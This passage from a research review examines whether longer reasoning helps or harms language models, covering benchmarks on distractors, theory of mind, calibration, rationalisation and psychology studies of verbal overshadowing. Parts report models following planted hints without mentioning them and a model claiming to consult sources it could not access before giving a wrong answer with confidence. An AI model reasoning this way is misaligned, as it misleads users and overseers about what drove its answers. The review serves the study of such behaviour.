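Longer reasoning caused no such fall on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, even though one of them contains irrelevant information. Gema and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant facts in that set are easier to ignore than the distractors in their own tasks, which look like harder problems. The models also wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per problem, so the test didn't reach the lengths at which they failed elsewhere. On nine tasks that earlier researchers had collected because larger models did worse on them, more thinking mostly made no difference or helped. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their own tasks are artificial.

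Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, looked for the same effect in 11 established benchmarks, covering science questions, document search, social bias and customer service, among other things. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In some versions of the benchmarks, they added long passages that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. They then repeated the natural condition, ranking five answers by length. Without the passages, longer answers were worse on some benchmarks, including the one on social bias, and better on others. With the passages, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and model for which the paper reports results.

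Different training or a larger model may reduce this weakness. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with an extra reward for identifying the useful information in a cluttered prompt. With random documents in the prompt, its average score rose from 35.7 to 55.5. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised it to 38.1. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring stray instructions in a reference text, but helped larger models.

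### What other people believe and mean

Some researchers expect long reasoning to harm social judgment most, because social judgment offers few intermediate steps that a model can check. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. One of their three benchmarks, HiToM, uses stories in which people move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. The easiest questions ask where the object is, while the hardest involve four levels of belief, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks David thinks it is.

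On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at low effort to 69.3% at high effort. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% with thinking off and 48.1% with no limit on its thinking, but 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The gap between models with and without long reasoning was widest on the hardest questions, where DeepSeek R1 scored 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3, a related model without long reasoning, scored 60.8%. Part of the problem was the multiple-choice format, because R1 tried to justify the answer options one by one instead of following the story. When the researchers removed the options, its overall score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%.

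A simpler explanation for some of these errors is the limit on response length. Gong and colleagues generally limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and R1's wrong answers cluster in that range. Many of them may have been unfinished, in which case stopping the thinking early would help just by leaving room for an answer.

Effort also made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks, which include questions about feelings and intentions in ordinary situations. The large drops were on HiToM, which mostly requires keeping careful track of details and has one correct answer to each question. So this study gives little support to the idea that extra thinking harms social judgment in general.

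Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models which reading the speaker meant. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking shifted the interpretation of "some" or "or" towards the literal one. GPT-5 also chose the everyday reading of "some" less often at high effort than at minimal effort, by 20.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4 moved in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too in the main test, but not when the answer format changed.

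Compared with no thinking, 128 tokens of thinking raised Qwen3-8B's share of everyday readings of "some" by 37.2 points, while 1,024 tokens lowered it by 21.8. This rise and fall matches the view's prediction, but only in one model on a fixed set of sentences. The literal reading also isn't strictly wrong, and thinking improved the same model's understanding of indirect answers (by 17.5 points on one test) and figurative language (by 10.7). The damage was mostly limited to words that also have a technical meaning in logic. As with the false paradoxes, the model seems to treat an ordinary sentence as if it were a familiar type of problem.

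### Common sense

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that should be easy for people but include a trap for models. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Turning on thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Changes in individual categories were much larger.

| What the question tests | GPT-5.4, change in points | Claude Opus 4.6, change in points |
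|---|---|---|
| Recognising a request or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Noticing an answer stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Avoiding stereotyped assumptions | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Reading the scope of a key word | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Following negations and exceptions | −13.3 | 0.0 |
| Avoiding common errors about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang suggests that in the categories that got worse, the model's first intuition was sometimes right and further reasoning led it to abandon the right answer. But each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs of each question, while the published totals imply three, in which case a 20-point change is a difference of three answers out of 15. Only two categories improved substantially in both models, and none got substantially worse in both. One of the two was noticing an answer stated in the question, which Opus 4 failed to do when it counted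 26 games. The overall gain also did not hold on a Chinese translation of the questions, where thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 65.7% and Opus 4.6's from 83.3% to 80.0%.

### Newer models

Several studies published since July 2026 have tested more recent models, though on different tasks. The closest to the counting questions is *DecoyCount* (2026), which asks models to count things in images that contain decoys. It compares a neutral prompt with a general instruction to try harder and with a hint about the particular trap. When the decoys were duplicates, GPT-6 Astra scored 26.4% with the neutral prompt, 24.6% with the general instruction and 71.6% with the hint. The general instruction helped with some other decoys, adding about 11 points where the trap was a prior expectation, but the hint always helped more. Decoys thus still mislead current models, but telling the models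 to try harder rarely made their answers much worse.

In other tests, effort made little difference. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of 85 visual problems, Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate when it spent 31 times as much per problem. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, which tested whether models could identify a word's meaning in a sentence, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% at its lowest effort and 94.6% at its highest. Results varied more by model in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), which tests expressions such as "here" and "this", whose reference depends on the situation. GPT-5.2's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest effort. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each lost some accuracy when they moved up to their highest tested setting.

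*CaveBench* (2026) gave two models 200 questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. Going from low to high effort cut a Gemini model's accuracy from 15.5% to 8.0%, but raised Sol's from 59.5% to 74.0%. The Gemini model may have done worse because more effort led it to consider more details of each image, some of which it misread. If so, extra thinking would do the most harm to models that are already bad at the task.

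The best evidence of improvement comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgment of AI agents that run experiments. After a small pilot, the researchers registered their plan, then varied reasoning effort on 66 new tasks. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Models from the same developer can therefore respond differently to extra thinking, and the declines that Gema and colleagues found in 2025 may not persist in the successors of the models they tested.

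## The view that longer thinking hardens a first answer

Claude Opus 4 abandoned a right answer when it miscounted two games as 26. Some researchers worry more that a model will keep a wrong answer and become more confident in it. They think a model often leans towards a conclusion early and uses its remaining thinking tokens to justify it. The answer then rarely changes, but it looks better supported, so confidence rises faster than accuracy.

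*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes one possible mechanism, hypothesis lock-in, in which the first few tokens of reasoning commit the model to a hypothesis. Every later token depends on those before it, so text that fits the hypothesis is more likely to follow than text that contradicts it. When the model states its confidence, it therefore relies mostly on text that supports the hypothesis.

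Their own experiment gives this idea little support. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 47 trick questions at four reasoning lengths. Its confidence matched its accuracy best at the longest, about 2,048 tokens. They also accept that real models can change their hypothesis partway through.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The usual measure of calibration groups a model's answers by stated confidence, then compares the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If group *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *n* answers,

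*calibration error* = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × | *share right*ₘ − *confidence*ₘ |.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions after brief and after long thinking:

| Thinking | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 4 |
| Brief | 90% | 50 | 41 | 82% | 8 |
| Long | 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Long | 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 15 |

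Long thinking raises accuracy from 69% to 70% and average confidence from 75% to 84%. Calibration error rises from 6 points (half of 4 plus half of 8) to 14 (a fifth of 10 plus four fifths of 15).

The error can also fall without the model getting better at judging itself. If a model always reports 90% confidence, its error is 30 points when 60% of its answers are right and 10 points when 80% are.

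*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of effort on five sets of questions with answer keys. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. But on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

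Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Because all of these answers are wrong, the calibration error equals the model's average confidence in them. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. Extra thinking therefore made o3-mini more confident in its wrong answers but had little effect on Claude's confidence. This comparison leaves out the mistakes that extra thinking corrected.

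### Climate statements and cancer hazards

The best-known result for this view comes from a test of how well a model judges experts' confidence. Many statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are labelled with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the labels from 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to restore them. Its ratings were 6% too confident on average with thinking off, and 21.3% too confident with a thinking budget of 384 tokens.

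They repeated the test with classifications from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which sorts substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Gemini's overconfidence rose from 15.6% with thinking off to 35.6% with 320 tokens of thinking.

Accuracy changed less regularly. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% with thinking off to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to about 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the early rise may be chance, but the later fall is less likely to be. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% when thinking was turned on and ended at 62.2%.

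Because Gemini was rating the experts' confidence, the result shows it overstating how settled the science is, not being too sure of its own answers. The reported increase also came within the first few hundred tokens, so a long process of self-justification can't explain it.

Access to a search engine made far more difference than thinking did. It raised the accuracy of the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models lacked evidence more than reasoning ability. That may be right, but the labels are in published reports, so some searches may have found the answer itself.

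### Wrong answers that gather detail

Factual questions show more closely how confidence builds. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* tested the effect of more thinking time on models that could answer "I don't know". On SimpleQA, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b increased its share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at lower effort.

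In one case, the model had to recall when a scientist received an honour. At low effort it gave up. At high effort it suggested "maybe in 2005", then proposed checking the scientist's CV and referred to an online list of recipients, although it had no access to either. It later wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. The paper describes this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or invent support for what one already believes.

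In the paper, the eventual wrong answer first appeared, on average, 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. Since the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, the answer probably appeared after more tokens. But at high effort the model wrote most of its reasoning after the wrong answer had appeared, and it kept repeating that answer.

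Some models did the opposite. Grok-3 mini's wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA fell 4.4 points at higher effort. In 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an error, it declined to answer, so extra thinking seems to have made it less sure of its answers.

The paper also gives a formal version of the limit that Hobor and colleagues suggested for numerical estimates. If *A* is the true answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its response, then for any given question

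*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its response can't reveal more about the truth than the model already contains. A search tool removes this limit. When GPT-5 mini could search, more thinking raised its accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

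### Reading a model's activity before it reasons

Readers can't tell from the text of a model's reasoning alone whether the model had already settled on its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) therefore examined internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token, in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. The hint was a remark that an expert favoured the option, a tag marking it as correct, or an earlier answer that the researchers had written as if the model had given it.

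The researchers called the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it chose that option with or without the hint, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. Motivated and aligned reasoning end in the same answer and can look identical. To make the test harder, they excluded cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the type of reasoning from the model's internal activity. Before the model had written anything, the probes scored between 65% and 82% at picking out motivated cases. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another type, so guessing would give 50%. These early probes separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all the reasoning. Probes that used the activity at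 the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

Another probe predicted which option had been hinted. In one test on Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, probes could also recover the hint when the model didn't follow it, so recovering the hint doesn't prove that the hint determined the answer.

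The early predictions fit the idea that models decide first and justify afterwards. They also fit a milder explanation, that the model hasn't yet decided and the probe detects that it doesn't have the answer and would be easy to sway. The experiment did not vary the length of thinking, so it can't show that more thinking makes the problem worse. It does suggest that the problem is greater on common-sense questions, because models followed hints much more often on those than on algebra, where they followed them least.

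### Sources that look rigorous

Outside experiments, a model is more likely to encounter a persuasive source than a planted hint. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps, and asked them to settle on one estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented the claim.

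In some versions, the analyst described a sound method but reported an impossible statistic. In one, the analyst estimated 75% from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The correct margin is about 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 1.7 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed such claims on their own, it identified the impossible interval every time.

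In the chat, models mostly failed to use this ability. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

*influence* = (*model's estimate* − *others' average*) / (*analyst's estimate* − *others' average*),

so that 0 means the model sided with the others and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. In the customer example, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15.4% of its reasoning, and in 65% of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway.

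The researchers ran four models with thinking on and off. In both modes, the analyst's influence with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the influence with valid ones, so thinking neither caused nor removed the bias. But in three of the four models, thinking increased the advantage of a detailed, plausible claim over a bare one, with the largest increase in Qwen3-32B (from 0.11 to 0.24). Some of this increase may be good judgment, since a sound method is a reason to trust a source.

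Telling models to think carefully and evaluate the sources critically made almost no difference. A checklist of the relevant statistical errors had a larger effect, reducing the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.39 and that of valid statistics by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley interpret this as general suspicion rather than discernment, but GPT-5.4 looks fairly discerning, with reductions of 0.22 and 0.04.

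Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, also found that a specific instruction was more promising than extra thinking. He gave seven models 30 business scenarios, with and without details known to bias people. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as it used more thinking tokens, nor did it consistently rise. Five scenarios tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five, though five are too few to rule out chance (*p* = 0.057). The range of thinking lengths was also narrow, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging only 620 tokens even when the limit was 8,192.

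### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. If reasoning mainly built a case for the first answer, they should have been worse calibrated. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

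Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they went on, but the other models' did not. On a question about ancient Athens, one reasoning model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence dropped when it considered Pericles, which lock-in doesn't predict, and recovered when it ruled him out. When the researchers removed the exploration of alternatives and the backtracking from the reasoning, calibration got worse.

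Qwen3 was the only model in the study that could run with thinking on or off, which makes it the cleanest comparison. But its published results with thinking on are identical to those for another model, QwQ, on every measure in the main tables. One set is probably a copying error, so the comparison needs checking.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports similar evidence from tasks with several valid solutions. Longer reasoning made models less overconfident, and more reflection helped them find more of the solutions.

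These findings are compatible with those of Mei and colleagues, who also saw calibration improve where extra effort raised accuracy substantially. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose only slightly, and on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. They also had a fresh copy of the model read the reasoning and restate the confidence. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

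How a model uses its extra tokens may therefore matter more than how many it uses. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label the habits in 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 small models. They measured each habit's "lift", the accuracy of answers whose reasoning shows the habit minus the accuracy of the other answers. Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and voiced doubt much more often than ordinary models. In text-only tasks, the lift was 12.4 points for self-correction, 1.0 for testing hypotheses and −13.9 for voicing doubt. Matching confidence to the strength of the argument had a lift of 79.6 points, but reasoning models did this no more often than ordinary ones.

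That last figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before deciding whether the model's confidence was justified. Question difficulty also distorts the comparison, since a model has more to correct on a hard problem. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight attempts at the same mathematics problem by a small reasoning model, attempts with well-matched confidence had a 31-point advantage, and those with self-correction had a 27-point advantage. Voicing doubt made almost no difference. Training therefore encourages at least one useful habit, but a model that expresses doubt isn't necessarily reasoning well.

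### Persuasion or rationalisation

Rising confidence isn't a fault in itself, since someone who examines a claim and finds good reasons for it should become surer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a way to distinguish this from rationalisation across many questions. A rational reasoner can't know in advance which way the next piece of evidence will point, because if it could, it should already have changed its belief. For any starting belief *b*, a probability between 0 and 1, the expected change Δ*b* should therefore be zero:

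*E*[Δ*b* | *b*] = 0.

To test this, He and colleagues fit the line Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b*. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If a model revises its probabilities for three claims from 20%, 50% and 80% to 10%, 50% and 90%, the slope is one third. A positive slope means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned.

He et al. used a separate model to extract the beliefs from the text. They found positive slopes across many models in forecasts, in debates from the Reddit forum Change My View, and in predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

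A positive slope can also come from a model correcting first estimates that were too cautious. If events it initially rates at 80% happen 90% of the time, moving from 80% to 90% is an improvement. Researchers can check for this in forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, but they can't do so in debates about values.

For questions whose answers can't be checked against an outcome, a better test is to change something and see whether the verdict changes. If removing an irrelevant influence, such as the user's framing of a moral question, flips the verdict, and the reasoning never mentioned that influence, the stated reasons were not the whole cause. The experimenter can also invalidate a reason the model presents as decisive. If that reason had persuaded the model, it should become less confident or change its verdict, but if the model was rationalising, it will tend to find another reason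 for the same verdict. Running both tests at several levels of effort would show whether length matters. If longer thinking hardens a first answer, invalidating a good reason should affect the verdict less as the number of thinking tokens grows.

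## The view that some judgments are better left unanalysed

On this view, looking for reasons can make a judgment worse, whereas a model that rationalises has already reached its verdict before it looks for them. People recognise faces, notice that a sentence sounds wrong and prefer one jam to another without being able to explain how, and the explanation they give when asked may be a poor guide to the judgment. If language models make judgments of this sort, even brief reasoning could make some of their answers worse, and longer reasoning wouldn't correct them.

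The view draws on two claims about people. The first is that putting a judgment into words can make it worse, and the second is that people make better decisions after a break than after spending the same time thinking. Psychologists tested these claims in different experiments, and one has held up better than the other, although the advice to trust your gut sounds similar to the advice to sleep on a decision.

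### Explaining a preference

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared students' preferences with the opinions of experts. In their first study, 49 college students judged brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who only gave their preferences. In the second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's.

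Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each kind of analysis. Asking for reasons can focus people on the wrong criteria. A student might mention how easily a jam spreads because that is easy to put into words, and then choose a jam on that basis. Evaluating many attributes makes judgments more moderate, because every course has some good and some bad features and the courses start to look alike.

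The first explanation fits how Claude Opus 4 came to rely on sleep and stress when it predicted students' grades. If the second applied to a model, its ratings would cluster towards the middle of the scale.

Expert opinion is a questionable standard for jam, because a student who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't mistaken about her own taste. The first study, which was also small, shows that analysis moved students' preferences away from the experts', but not that it led them to jams they would enjoy less. The second study had five times as many participants and a better standard, since experts may know things about a course that a student can't foresee.

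### Describing a face

The classic experiment on putting a perception into words, by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), used a video of a bank robbery. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the experiment for AI models, summarises the original. Participants watched the 30-second video and worked on something else for 20 minutes. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from eight faces that fitted much the same description. Of those who had written a description, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others. This effect is known as verbal overshadowing.

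For a *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna and colleagues had many laboratories repeat the experiment to an agreed plan. Writing the description 20 minutes after the video, shortly before seeing the faces, lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. Writing it straight after the video and then waiting lowered them by only 4 points. The effect is therefore real, but it is smaller than the original 26 points and depends heavily on timing. A reasoning model always writes its working immediately before it answers, which is closer to the arrangement that caused the larger drop.

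The effect also has limits that matter for models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of how language affects perception, reports that describing a colour makes people worse at recognising it later. But Liu and colleagues note that psychologists did not find the effect for logical problems or for things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement. Words can also help perception. According to the review, people find an object faster in a cluttered scene if they say its name aloud, though naming slows them down when the object doesn't look much like what the name suggests. The trouble therefore seems to come from a poor fit between the words and the thing, not from verbal thought in general.

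### Setting a problem aside

In *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (2009), Sio and Ormerod combined the results of 117 studies and found that a break from an unsolved problem helped on average. It helped most on tasks that require many different ideas, and less on word and visual puzzles that need a single insight. The benefit was larger when people had worked on the problem longer before the break, and smaller when a demanding task filled the break.

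*A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) discusses several reasons why a break might help. One is that people lose their "mental set", the approach they were stuck in, and return to the problem with a fresh view. Another is that their minds wander back to the problem for short periods, so they continue to work on it during the break. This would explain why a demanding task, which leaves less room for stray thoughts, reduces the benefit. Not all studies support that explanation. Smeekens and Kane (2016) found in three studies that people who reported more wandering thoughts during a break did not come up with more creative ideas afterwards.

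Incubation research mostly concerns people who are stuck and need a new idea. It doesn't show that a break improves a choice between options when all the relevant facts are already available.

### Distraction before a choice

In 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that some judgments are better left unanalysed. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) describes the experiment that made the claim famous. Participants read 12 facts about each of four fictional cars, one fact at a time. The best car had nine good features, two others had six, and the worst had three. One group then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the other solved anagrams. The anagram group made better choices. The group that thought about the cars did no better than chance, which is about 25% correct with four cars.

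To explain this result, Dijksterhuis and Nordgren proposed unconscious thought theory. They argued that conscious thought can handle only a few pieces of information at once, but unconscious thought can combine many and continues while people solve the anagrams. The theory predicts that distraction helps with complex choices but not simple ones.

Other researchers often failed to find the effect. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn counted 55 published experiments, most of them about choosing cars, apartments, roommates or job applicants. In 25 of these, people did better after distraction. In 26 there was no significant difference, and in four people did better after deliberation. In all but one of the studies that found the effect, the people who deliberated had performed at chance. When deliberators did better than chance, the advantage of distraction nearly always disappeared. This suggests that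 many of the positive results occurred because the people who deliberated did unusually badly.

Supporters of the theory replied that the effect appears only under the right conditions. A meta-analysis by Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues found an average benefit from distraction of 0.22 standard deviations. The benefit was larger when participants received the facts about each option together and with a picture, when they had to form an overall impression, and when the distraction was a word search.

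Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran an experiment that met all of these conditions. The 399 students each made two choices, one between cars and one between apartments. They saw 48 facts for 2.5 seconds each, then deliberated before one choice and did a word search for three minutes before the other. After deliberating, 58.2% chose the best option, compared with 61.9% after the word search, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

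A non-significant difference could also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a real effect. Nieuwenstein and colleagues therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

*Bayes factor* = *P*(data | no effect) / *P*(data | effect).

The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 7.83, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at 7.83 / 8.83, or 89%. This result depends on the size of the effect being tested, which the researchers estimated from six experiments by supporters of the theory. In those experiments, 62% of distracted participants chose correctly, compared with 31% of those who deliberated. The data are weaker evidence against a much smaller benefit from distraction.

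Their meta-analysis also covered such smaller effects. Of its 61 experiments on complex choices, 12 significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation and 45 found no significant difference. The average benefit of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations. However, the significant benefits all came from less precise studies, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. When the researchers used a standard statistical correction to fill in ten presumed missing results, the average fell to 0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. The correction relies on an assumption about what was missing, but the largest study also suggests little or no benefit, without that assumption.

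Newell and Shanks made a broader criticism in their 2014 review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, which covers this research among other topics. They argued that psychologists had given the unconscious too much credit because they overlooked simpler explanations of famous results and too readily accepted conclusions that suited their intuitions.

### When deliberation makes no difference

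The large experiment supports thinking for longer no more than it supports distraction. Nieuwenstein and colleagues let half of the students decide how long to deliberate. These students took 23 seconds on average and chose correctly 56.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for those who had to deliberate for the full three minutes. The students had probably made up their minds while reading the facts. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that those who deliberated then searched their memories for support for their choice.

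If so, the students were doing what some researchers suspect language models do with their later thinking tokens. But building a case for their first choice should have made them more confident, and deliberation didn't make them significantly more confident than the word search did.

Medical decisions show a similar pattern. Interest in distraction as an aid to doctors grew after a study of clinical psychology students, who diagnosed two complex cases more accurately after four minutes on a word puzzle than after four minutes of thought. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined that study with the other experiments on clinicians and medical students. With each independent result counted once, the average benefit of distraction was 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.43. Distraction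 tended to help novices and hurt experts, the opposite of what supporters of the theory had suggested, though neither effect was clearly different from zero.

Deliberation did not consistently improve the clinicians' decisions either. In one experiment, family doctors could think about each case as long as they wanted, and they took a median of seven seconds. As Vadillo and colleagues point out, extra time can't help much if doctors do most of their thinking while they read the case notes.

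More recent evidence has not fully settled the question. In three experiments, Steindorf and colleagues had a total of 822 participants rate four apartments with 12 features each. Between reading and rating, participants either thought about the apartments for three minutes or did a memory task with letters. Distraction led to better ratings in the first two experiments but not in the third. In the first two, participants who spent less time thinking about the apartments also did better, except when the researchers interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. Steindorf and colleagues suggest that becoming aware of one's thoughts weakens the effect. That may be right, but an effect that appears in only some of the same team's similar experiments is weak support for advising anyone to stop thinking about a decision.

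### Giving models the tasks that trip people up

Liu and colleagues asked whether such findings can predict where reasoning will worsen a language model's performance. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had reported that verbal thinking makes people perform worse, wrote hundreds or thousands of new problems for most of them, and compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning. Most of the models were ordinary 2024 models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to, with up to 1,000 tokens for the response. Three models were tested on all six tasks, and the table shows their scores without reasoning and then with it.

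| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from a hidden grammar (% right) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
| Matching faces (% right) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Learning labels that have exceptions (rounds needed, fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction, largest set (% right) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
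| Judging water levels in tilted glasses (% right) | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing the best apartment, closest contests (% right) | 47 → 45 | 50 → 62 | 35 → 50 |

The harm carried over clearly for the hidden grammar, the faces and the labels with exceptions. Reasoning had mixed effects or none on the other three tasks.

The grammar task uses a network of arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following a path from start to finish spells a valid string. The model is given 15 valid strings, but not the network, and has to judge whether a new string follows the same rules. Half of the new strings are valid, and the rest have one wrong letter. People can learn to do this better than chance without being able to state the rules. Some studies, but not all, find that people do worse when told to look for rules.

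The biggest gap was between o1-preview, which got 57.7% right, and GPT-4o answering directly, which got 94.0% on the same 440 problems. These are different models, so training may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o's own fall of 23 points when it reasoned first is better evidence that reasoning hurts accuracy. Reasoning made no significant difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though.

In one failure, GPT-4o began by stating that all the example strings had seven letters, although nine of the 15 were shorter, and then rejected a valid string because it had six. The model stated a false rule and applied it, which isn't quite what psychologists mean by losing an intuition. A direct answer would not have committed it to any rule. Telling the model to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a sensible method for this task, raised accuracy on a subset of problems only to 68.4%.

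### Faces that stay in view

The face task looks like the closest parallel to human verbal overshadowing. The model sees a computer-generated face and picks the same person from five other faces, all of which fit one description of age, race, hair and eyes. All six models tested did worse when they reasoned, although the drop was not significant for one.

The parallel is weaker than it looks because the people in the 1990 experiment had to rely on memory, which their descriptions may have distorted, while the models had access to every picture as they answered. What the models wrote could not replace the original image, though it could draw their attention to the wrong details.

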